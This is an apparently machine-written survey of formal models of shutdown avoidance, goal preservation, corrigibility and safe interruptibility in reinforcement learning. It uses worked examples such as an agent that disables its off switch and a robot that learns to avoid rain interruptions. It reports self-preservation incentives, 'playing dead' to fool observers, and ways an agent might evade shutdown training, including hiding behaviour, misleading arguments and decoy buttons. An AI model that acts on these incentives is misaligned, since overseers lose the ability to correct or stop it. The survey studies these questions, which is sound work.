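# Formal Models of Safe Interruptibility, Self-Modification and Corrigibility in Reinforcement Learning

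## How reinforcement learning agents are modelled and why interruption is a problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts repeatedly in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer chooses the reward to suit the task, for instance a point for every box that a robot carries into a warehouse. The people in charge of the agent will sometimes want to stop it, take over its controls for a while, or give it a different goal. Any of these interventions can lower the reward that the agent goes on to collect, so the best strategy for collecting reward may include avoiding them, even if the designer built in nothing like a fear of death. Researchers have studied this problem in several mathematical models, most of which share a few definitions.

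### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward r for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state must include whatever still matters about the past. For example, if a robot cut the wire of its off switch an hour ago, its present state must include the fact that the wire is cut.

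A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the total reward from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps this infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Two value functions do most of the work in what follows. The V-value of a state, Vπ(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following π. The Q-value, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π only afterwards. One step of reward links them:

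Qπ(s, a) = the expected value of r + γVπ(s′)

An optimal policy has the highest possible V-value in every state. An agent with the optimal Q-values needs no further planning, since it can look up its current state and take the action with the highest Q-value.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Usually the agent starts without the transition probabilities and has to estimate Q-values from experience. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic algorithms, both keep a table of estimates and correct one entry after each step. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, an early paper on interrupting agents while they learn, rest their analysis on the difference between the two rules. Q-learning uses

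Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · (largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) ]

and Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ], where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

The learning rate α determines how much a single experience changes the estimate. Sarsa is named after the data it needs: state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the current estimate for some action is 6. The agent takes the action, earns 1, and arrives in a state where the table gives 10 for carrying on and 2 for stopping. An operator then overrides the agent and makes it stop. Q-learning computes 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) = 6.4, the same as without the operator. Sarsa computes 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 2) = 5.68. The override has lowered Sarsa's estimate for the earlier action, and if this happens often enough, Sarsa will teach the agent to avoid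 states where operators intervene.

Sarsa is on-policy, which means it estimates the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including any overrides by the operator. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can estimate the value of the best behaviour while the agent follows a different one. However, its estimates converge to the optimal values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and an operator who always steps in at the same state prevents that.

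Q-learning ignores the override only because the override took the form of an action. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it receives 0. The robot experiences this intervention as part of the environment, where going for a box sometimes yields no reward. The average reward for carrying falls to 0.5, below the reward for sorting, and the robot has more reason to stay inside. An off-policy rule does not prevent this, because the altered task has a different optimal policy. The effect of an interruption on what the agent learns therefore depends heavily on whether a model places it in the environment or in the agent's own behaviour.

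### Agents that act on their whole history

MDPs are convenient but too simple for some questions about shutdown. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails if the agent is permanently shut down or a robot is wrecked. For such cases, theorists use history-based agents, whose actions can depend on everything they have done and observed.

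Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, set out a version that serves for most of the later work. At each step the agent sends out an action a and receives a percept e. The record of all actions and percepts so far is the history h, and a policy maps each history to an action. The agent also has a belief, a function that gives the probability of every possible percept after a given history and action. A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. The value functions keep their shape, with histories in place of states:

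Qπ(h, a) = the expected value of u(hae) + γVπ(hae)

Here hae is the history h followed by the new action a and percept e, and the agent takes the expectation under its own belief. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which each percept contains a reward and u returns the latest reward. In the more general form, a designer can define the goal by what the agent does and observes, instead of having to use a single reward signal.

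AIXI is the best-known history-based agent. Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it as the optimal policy in a weighted mixture of possible environments. In the usual version, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes in plain language, the mixture covers every computable environment and gives exponentially more weight to simpler ones, and no computer can carry out the calculation.

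The change of setting also changes what counts as self-modification. A Q-learner constantly updates its table, which changes how it responds to a given state. Everitt and colleagues still treat it as following one fixed policy from histories to actions, because its learning rule already determines what it will do after any history. They count an action as self-modification only if it replaces the policy or the utility function itself.

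### An agent with an off switch

A small example shows where the incentive comes from. An agent earns 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, so running for ever is worth 10. After its first step an operator will, with probability one half, switch it off for good, and an agent that is off earns nothing. It can leave the switch alone:

1 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 5.5

Or it can spend the first step disabling the switch, earn 0 on that step, and run undisturbed from then on:

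0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Disabling the switch gives the agent a much higher expected return than leaving it enabled. To choose this action, the agent only has to predict the consequences of both options and compare their expected returns. It has learned nothing wrong, and its reward may describe the task perfectly well.

The result depends on giving being off a value of zero. If being off instead has a total value of F, counted from the moment of shutdown, leaving the switch alone is worth 5.5 + 0.45F, and disabling it is still worth 9. Another option is for the agent to spend its first step, again for no reward, making sure that the shutdown happens. This is worth 0.9F.

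| Value of being off (F) | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Make sure of shutdown | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 9 | 0 | Disable |
| 8 | 9.1 | 9 | 7.2 | Leave alone |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave alone |
| 13 | 11.35 | 9 | 11.7 | Make sure of shutdown |

When F is below about 7.8, the agent does best to disable the switch, and when F is above about 12.2, it does best to bring the shutdown about. Between these values it does best to leave the switch alone, but only because tampering loses it one step's reward. Without that loss, disabling the switch would give the agent 0.45 × (10 − F) more than leaving it alone, so the agent would be neutral only when F is exactly 10, the value of the future it gives up. A designer who relied on that balance would have to set F correctly in every situation, and in a realistic task the value of carrying on varies from one situation to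 the next.

The same flip appears in a theorem about history-based agents. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the agent receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. In the paper's model, this has the same effect as a permanent state with reward 0. Suppose the agent knows its true environment. If all rewards are non-negative and at least one available action has nonzero value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

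Subtracting a constant from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but subtracting it only from the rewards earned while running can change them. In the example, subtracting 2 from each of those rewards makes work pay −1 and tampering −2, while being off still pays 0. Leaving the switch alone is then worth −5.5, disabling it −11, and making sure of the shutdown −2, so the agent that preferred to disable its switch now prefers to be shut down. If the payoff for being off had also dropped by 2 per step, the original ranking would not have changed. The agent's choice depends on how the payoff for being off compares with the payoff for running, and a designer who never thinks about shutdown has still, in effect, chosen a payoff for being off.

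### The argument that an agent will keep its goal

Interest in these incentives owes much to an informal argument in Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, cited in later papers as 2008, when it appeared in conference proceedings). Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted", and self-protection is one of them. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can play no more chess once it is turned off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly by the robot's own measure.

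Goal preservation follows from how an agent evaluates a change to its utility function. Suppose an agent with utility function u considers replacing it with another, u′. It can predict that its later self would choose whatever is best by u′, but it makes the present decision by u. Judged by u, actions chosen to maximise u′ can do no better than actions chosen to maximise u, and will usually do worse, so the agent keeps u. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books. By the agent's original goal, this is worse than merely losing interest in books, because the agent would then work against that goal.

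Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function may refer to itself in a way that makes the agent score highest by rewriting it. Storing the function may take so many resources that the agent benefits from deleting an unused part. In a conflict, an agent may gain by adding a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, and letting its opponent see this, which makes its threat credible. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds a case closer to human oversight, in which a criminal system might agree to add law-abiding terms to its utility function to avoid incarceration. Whether an agent preserves its goals thus depends on what it gains or loses by doing so. The same was true of disabling the switch.

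The argument also assumes that the agent foresees how a change of goal would affect its later behaviour, and that it judges that behaviour by its current goal. A given system may not satisfy these assumptions. Everitt and colleagues formalised both and found that agents lacking either one can modify themselves in harmful ways. A more basic objection is that advanced AI need not consist of goal-directed planners. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) attributes this view to the researcher Eric Drexler, and also reports the reply that people will have strong incentives to turn specialised tools into general agents anyway.

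### Three questions that are easy to confuse

One question is whether interruption distorts learning when people repeatedly stop or override an agent that is still learning and continues afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, so the goal doesn't need to change and the only concern is that interruptions might bias learning. Safe interruptibility is, roughly, the property that interruptions do not stop the agent from learning what would be optimal if no one ever interrupted it again. The contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa is relevant to this question. It has little bearing on the agent with the off switch, which compared 9 with 5.5 and had nothing to learn because it already knew its situation fully.

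Another question is whether an agent will modify itself, which can happen without any human intervention. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command in place of a move. The command resets its utility function to a constant 1, so every history then has maximum utility, however the agent plays. A designer would want the agent to keep its original goal, and according to Omohundro's argument, an agent that meets the premises will do so.

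An agent's designer may have got its goal wrong and want to correct it, or to shut the agent down before it does damage. Corrigibility is the property of tolerating or assisting such correction without manipulating the people who may order it. Goal preservation is an obstacle to corrigibility. The chess player avoids rewriting its own utility function because the  change would cause a loss as measured by its present goal. The loss is the same whoever makes the edit, so the agent has the same reason to stop a programmer from making it. The literature review by Everitt, Lea and Hutter accordingly lists reliability, meaning that an agent keeps pursuing the goal its designers gave it, separately from corrigibility. A fully reliable agent could still resist every attempt to repair a mistake in that goal.

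## When a reward-maximising agent will avoid being shut down

The agent with the off switch disabled it when being off was worth little, and arranged its own shutdown when being off was worth a lot. One example cannot show which behaviour to expect from an agent whose goal nobody has inspected. Researchers have since proved several theorems about which to expect, and these differ mostly in their assumptions about the goal.

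### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) holds the environment fixed and varies the reward function. The environment is a finite MDP in which each state has a reward that the agent collects on every step it spends there. Shutdown is a terminal state, where every action leads back to the same state, so an agent that is off keeps collecting that state's reward.

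Suppose an agent in a start state can switch itself off or enter one of two rooms, A and B. Once in a room it can stay there or move to the other room, but it can't go back to the start. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three states where it can end up:

| Off | Room A | Room B | Where the agent settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
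| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room B |

Whatever the discount factor, the agent does best to go straight to the state with the highest reward and stay there. In four of the six cases that means avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements the orbit of a reward function. Their proof uses the fact that if a reward function makes Off strictly the best choice, swapping the rewards of Off and room A produces one that makes room A better than Off. Different functions stay different after the swap, so the functions that favour shutdown can never outnumber the ones that don't. In the theorems, "most" means that at least as many members of every orbit favour one option as favour the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens this result by using several swaps at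 once. In the original paper's example, which has three states besides shutdown where the agent can stay put, the lower bound on the share of functions that avoid shutdown rises from half to three quarters. The 2022 paper also extends the argument to agents that do not act optimally, provided that changing the rewards can redirect their choices.

The result that covers the widest range of environments concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent will not stay permanently in any given state. A robot might pass through the middle of a room without staying there, but it can't leave a terminal state, so avoiding a permanent stay in one means never entering it. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man and find that, if the rules are fixed, dying immediately is a mistake under most scoring systems.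 Their result for agents that discount the future requires a stricter condition on the environment. When two actions are compared, the options after one must include a relabelled copy of all the options after the other.

"Power" in the paper's title means, roughly, the average reward per step that an agent could obtain from a state onwards by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has power ½, the average of one draw, and room A has power ⅔, the average of the higher of two draws. The action that leads to more power is usually the better choice, but Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which that action (¾ against ⅔) is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

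The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting rearrangements of a reward function predicts behaviour. An agent maximises the reward function it actually has, whatever the rearranged versions would favour. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers produces a robber, but this does not mean the person helps only by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime much more likely.

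Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on the way a modeller draws the graph, by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the example above had ten such states beside rooms A and B, and the agent could enter any of the twelve directly, ten twelfths of the rearrangements would send it to Dreamland. If this count predicted behaviour, designers could remove the danger by offering agents a large enough Dreamland. A capable agent would more plausibly value ten nearly identical states alike, but then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, including in the case of shutdown.

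A defender can reply that the count should include only outcomes that matter to the agent's goal, and that more of these are available to the agent when it is running than when it is off. That seems right for many goals, but it requires a premise about which goals agents acquire, and the model doesn't include one. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They accept that some rearrangements are more likely than others because designers try to choose good rewards, but they reply that a reward function without the bad incentive may be hard to find. They also caution that real agents are rarely optimal, and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

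Avoiding shutdown is also different from taking control from people. Thorstad points out that an agent that wants to save the whales would also seek power in the paper's sense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a qualified form of the claim that power is useful for most goals, and suggests that the claim will be more predictive when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

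### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, which may differ from the reward function its designers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

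Suppose the trained agent is in an unfamiliar state and can either shut down or carry on. In this model, the shutdown state gives its reward only once. Carrying on can take the agent to a recurrent state, which it can return to repeatedly with certainty. Let V be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted like later rewards. If we ignore a discount factor common to both options, shutting down is worth r(off) and repeatedly visiting the recurrent state is worth V × r(rec).

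With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that reaches the recurrent state on the next step and returns on every second step has V = 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.3. If the reward is 10 for shutdown and 1 for the recurrent state, shutting down is better, by 10 to 5.3. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on is better, by 53 to 1. Krakovna and Kramar prove that whenever shutting down is better, swapping the rewards makes carrying on better, provided that V is above 1 and no reward is negative. V grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so V is above 1 for any recurrent state that a sufficiently patient agent can reach.

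Both reward functions in the example fit the training data equally well, because the theorem assumes that the agent never visited the shutdown state in training and can't get from its new state to any familiar one. If there are n suitable recurrent states, each reward function that favours shutdown has n partners that don't, and no two shutdown-favouring functions share a partner. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent with nine recurrent states. Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible functions.

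The restriction on negative rewards matters. If the reward is −1 for shutdown and −2 for the recurrent state, the agent compares −1 with about −10.5 and shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, it compares −2 with −5.3 and still shuts down. This agrees with Martin, Everitt and Hutter's earlier result for agents with only negative rewards.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the equal-likelihood assumption implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time can still work out that they shouldn't steal it, because they have learned about theft and about snakes. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, a goal that favours walking away is no more likely than its counterpart that favours stealing the snake, however much the agent has learned about stealing other things. Thorstad argues that modern systems learn general features of situations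 and apply them to new cases, imperfectly but far better than the assumption implies. An agent might likewise recognise a new shutdown request as one it should honour.

The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose training makes a goal that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of its nine partners. Within this group, the chance that the agent shuts down is then w/(w + 9), which is 10 per cent if w is 1 and 90 per cent if w is 81. The theorem gives the number of partners but does not specify w.

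Krakovna and Kramar list equal likelihood among the simplifications they want later work to relax. They can also fall back on the weaker claim that good behaviour in training does not by itself rule out a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. CoinRun supports this claim, since the agent learned the wrong goal. But that goal was closely tied to what had earned reward in training, which is more like Thorstad's picture of learning than like a random draw. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more would be sensible.

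### Preferences about a shutdown button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers an agent that already has preferences between lotteries, rather than counting possible goals. A lottery gives probabilities to whole sequences of states and actions. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone (Leave), try to prevent anyone from pressing it (Prevent), or try to get it pressed (Press). Thornley calls the last option Cause, but Thorstad's name, Press, is easier to remember. Suppose the button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed under Leave, 10 per cent under Prevent and 90 per cent under Press, and that the options affect only these probabilities.

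The First Theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and uses this to assess its options now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Press if everything else is the same.
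- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

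The agent has prospects P if someone presses the button and U if nobody does. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers U to P will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers P to U will reliably choose Press.

The proof shows that P is equally good to the agent whichever option it chose, because the three versions of P differ only in an action that the agent doesn't care about. The same is true of U. By Transitivity, if the agent prefers one version of U to one version of P, or the reverse, the same preference holds for every version. By Backward Induction, the agent treats Leave as a 50 per cent chance of P and a 50 per cent chance of U, and Prevent as a 10 per cent chance of P and a 90 per cent chance of U. If it prefers U, Prevent is the better option by Better Chances. If it prefers P, Press is better by the same reasoning.

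An agent with no preference between U and P has no such reason to interfere. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom be in that position. The theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires the agent either to prefer one of any two lotteries or to be exactly indifferent between them. For example, an agent that discovers facts might always prefer more of them for a given length of life. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life. If each life can contain zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long life, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them.

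Preventing or causing shutdown usually requires the agent to give something up, and the Third Theorem covers these cases. Suppose an agent would give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, and is indifferent between shutting down straight after discovering 50 facts and idling for one step first. It then prefers discovering nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now and shutting down, so it will sacrifice 50 facts to stay on for one more step. More generally, an agent that satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Option Set Independence and a mild condition on how it values sequences will sometimes make sacrifices to prevent or cause shutdown if it is patient at all, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

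In the earlier off-switch example, a more patient agent leaves the designer less margin for error. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent left the switch alone as long as the value of being off was within about 22 per cent of the value of running for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, that margin shrinks to about 2 per cent.

Thorstad objects that nobody in the First Theorem has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent could also change its preference after a request, for example because the request carries information. Suppose being off is worth 0 to an agent, and carrying on is worth 10 unless it leads to a disaster worth −100. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, carrying on is worth 8.9. If a request raises its estimate to 20 per cent, carrying on is worth −12,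 and the agent would rather be off. Every condition of the theorem can still hold, and the agent now prefers P to U, so it helps bring about the shutdown.

An agent may also value respecting people's requests, and so prefer honouring a request to ignoring it even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem does not apply to it.

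Defenders reply that a request changes the agent's estimate only as far as the agent trusts the person's judgement, and that the new estimate leads it to shut down only if it shares the person's idea of a disaster. An agent with the wrong goal may not share that idea. Defenders also argue that an agent that cares about requests can obey every one it receives and still prefer that nobody makes one. Before a request is made, such an agent is in Thornley's setting, with the request in place of the button. To be safe, it would also need an aversion to preventing requests.

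Thornley doubts that designers could train in an aversion broad enough to cover all the ways an agent might resist shutdown. They could penalise an agent for blocking the button, but it might still hide bad behaviour, argue misleadingly against shutdown, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. The designers would not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion or only a list of forbidden methods, or whether the aversion was strong enough to withstand an unusually attractive opportunity. The problem is worse if the agent is patient because, by the Third Theorem, it may make a significant sacrifice to find a method that training missed.

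Thorstad replies that this special training is necessary only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. An agent can fall well short of doing everything people want without being that bad. Some language models have kept working after a shutdown notice in tests, but in the study Thorstad examines most closely, the task was a list of maths problems. The reply is reasonable if the question is whether the theorems support fears of human extinction, as it is for Thorstad. It is less useful to a designer who wants to stop an agent over an ordinary mistake, because the agent then has less reason to think that carrying on would be terrible.

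Thornley uses the theorems to find a condition that designers could safely give up. Backward Induction and Better Chances look like unpromising candidates, since an agent without them could hardly plan or handle risk. Thornley is exploring agents that violate Completeness and have no preference between lives of different lengths, though Thorstad objects that such agents would perform worse.

### Keeping good shutdown behaviour in a new setting

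Some agents do shut down, if only because their rewards happen to favour it. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether such an agent will still shut down after its environment changes slightly. They mark certain states, which the agent can't leave, as safe and measure how long the agent takes to reach one.

Their first result covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the optimal value reaches a safe state in N steps or fewer on average. Then in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in at most N + 1 steps. The measure of similarity, a bisimulation metric, puts two states close together if each action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close.

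The theorem also requires that no unsafe state in the new environment closely resembles a safe one. Gunter and colleagues construct a case of "playing dead" in which this condition fails. They redirect every path to the off state to a near copy of it, where one action gives the agent a tiny reward and a tiny chance of becoming active again. However small this change is, no nearly optimal agent ever reaches the real off state. To an observer, the agent would appear to have shut down, possibly for a very long time.

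The second result is about a fixed policy whose outputs change only gradually with its inputs. Gunter and colleagues have language models in mind, and treat the model's internal numerical representation of a text as the state. For small enough changes to the environment, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by no more than the size of the change multiplied by a constant. With a single safe state, that constant is

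(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

where λ is closer to 1 the longer the agent tends to linger before shutting down. It is 6 for λ = 0.5, 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99, so the guarantee is much weaker for an agent that runs for a long time.

These results are compatible with those of Krakovna and Kramar, who assume a change so large that the agent can't reach any state it knows. They also use a weak definition of safety, which counts an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists at first. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step would make any agent safe by this definition.

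The permitted changes may be too small to be useful. Gunter and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling a test from real use and will represent the two more differently. Developers could at least measure that difference directly to find out when the guarantee no longer applies.

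## Safe interruptibility as a property of the learning rule

The agents in the previous section already had a goal and chose the best plan for it. Orseau and Armstrong ask how interruptions affect an agent that is still learning a task from a correct reward function. In their warehouse example, interrupting the robot to rescue it from the rain lowers its average reward for fetching a box from 1 to 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

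Designers can have good reasons to keep interruptions from affecting what an agent learns. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, gave the example of a Mars rover that engineers train on Earth. When the rover goes out of bounds, they shut it down, return it to its starting point and restart it. Nobody will be able to do this on Mars, so a rover that has learned to plan around these rescues has learned something false about the conditions it will work in.

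Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data would solve the problem for the warehouse robot, because rain is equally likely on every trip, but it fails when interruptions depend on how an episode is going. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which action b earns ½ on average and action a earns ⅓. Some of the episodes that begin with a go on to earn ⅔, and the operators interrupt all the others. Once they delete the interrupted episodes, a appears to be worth ⅔, so the agent switches to a, even though it is the worse action and the one that gets the agent interrupted.

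Armstrong had earlier proposed paying the agent a compensatory reward for each interruption. Orseau and Armstrong instead change where the interruption happens.

### Moving the interruption into the agent's policy

In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour and leaves the environment as it was. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I gives a number between 0 and 1 for every history. In the simplest case it is 1 if an operator has pressed the red button and 0 otherwise. It could also be an automatic detector that switches to 1 when a robot gets too close to a cliff.
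- The bound θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often an interruption takes effect. It can change over time.
- The interruption policy πINT determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping back from the cliff or standing still.

The interruption operator INTθ combines these with the agent's own policy π, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy:

INTθ(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) πINT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

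Here π(a | h) is the probability that π chooses action a after history h. If the operator has pressed the button and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its base policy with probability 0.1. If nobody has pressed it, the agent follows its base policy. θ is therefore the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it. The designers set θ as part of the agent.

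Under this scheme, the warehouse operator presses a button when it rains, and the robot walks indoors by itself. The robot then records a reward of 0 for "walk indoors", whereas in the original version it recorded 0 for "carry a box". The average reward for carrying a box now stays at 1, because the rainy trips no longer count as failed attempts to carry one.

This only works if the agent learns from the action it carried out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested two deep reinforcement learning agents in a small grid where an interruption could hold the agent in place, and where the agent could disable the interruption by taking a detour to press a button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the button, as the theory predicts. But the researchers first had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one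 it had proposed. The other agent, A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to press the button.

### Two meanings of "optimal"

Moving the interruption into the policy solves only part of the problem, as a second example from Orseau and Armstrong shows. The example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to state 2, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, action a again gives 1 and action b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take action b.

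Without interruptions, the agent does best to take a every time, which is worth

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

Now suppose interruptions take effect at least half the time. Starting from state 1, the same policy is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75

This is a generous estimate, since it assumes that no one interrupts the agent after its first visit to state 2. If the agent always takes b, it never enters state 2, nothing ever interrupts it, and it collects

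0.9 × 2 = 1.8

An agent that correctly predicts the reward it will collect when people interrupt it, and maximises that reward, therefore avoids state 2. For a general θ, the upper limit on the first policy's reward is 2 − θ/2, so avoiding state 2 is certainly better when θ is above 0.4. The warehouse robot behaves the same way, although the interruption here is an action.

Orseau and Armstrong call this base policy int-optimal, meaning that it is the best policy if interruptions continue. They want the agent to learn the ordinary optimal policy instead, and so to keep entering state 2. That agent earns less reward than the int-optimal one while interruptions continue, which the designers accept in exchange for an agent that doesn't avoid interruptions.

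### The formal definition

A standard for whether an agent "learns the optimal policy" must also make sense where mistakes can be permanent. Orseau and Armstrong take theirs from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). At each time t, the gap is the value of switching to an optimal policy from the agent's current situation, minus the value of continuing with the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero.

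The weak version allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes for ever, as long as they become rare enough. For example, an agent that makes a mistake at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) will have made 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. The proportion falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and keeps falling.

Interruption adds a complication, because the policy that generates the agent's history is INTθ(π), while the designers want to know how good π has become. Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by letting one policy extend another. The interruptible policy runs up to time t, and then the base policy takes over with no further interruptions. The gap is now

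V*(h) − Vπ(h), where h is a history that INTθ(π) has generated

and V* is the value of the optimal policy. Both values assume that nobody interrupts the agent after h. If this gap shrinks to zero, π is a strongly asymptotically optimal extension of INTθ(π), and if only its average does, π is a weakly optimal extension.

A base policy π is safely interruptible, in the strong or weak sense, if for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence of bounds θ rising to 1 makes π an optimal extension of INTθ(π) in that sense. Designers can therefore choose when to interrupt the agent and what it does during an interruption, but they may have to let θ rise slowly.

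In the two-state example, the int-optimal policy has a gap of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every step, so the average gap also stays at 0.2 and the policy fails even the weak test (Theorem 8). The ordinary optimal policy passes for any θ because its gap is zero from the start (Theorem 7). Designers who can finish training before anyone needs to interrupt the agent could therefore attach a fully reliable switch afterwards, but the problem is harder when people interrupt the agent while it is learning.

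### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

For learning agents, Orseau and Armstrong assume a finite MDP where the agent can reach any state from any other. As is usual, they also assume that rewards are bounded and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed, for instance as 1/n on the nth update of an entry. The agent explores with probability ε, which falls towards zero, by picking an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

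Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense under these conditions, as long as the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often (Theorem 14). Interruptions change the data but not the limit of the estimates. As ε falls to zero, the base policy converges to the actions with the highest estimates, which are optimal.

Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense (Theorem 15). Orseau and Armstrong prove that its estimates converge to the values of the interruptible policy. On average, each update brings the estimates closer to those values, apart from an error that vanishes as exploration declines.

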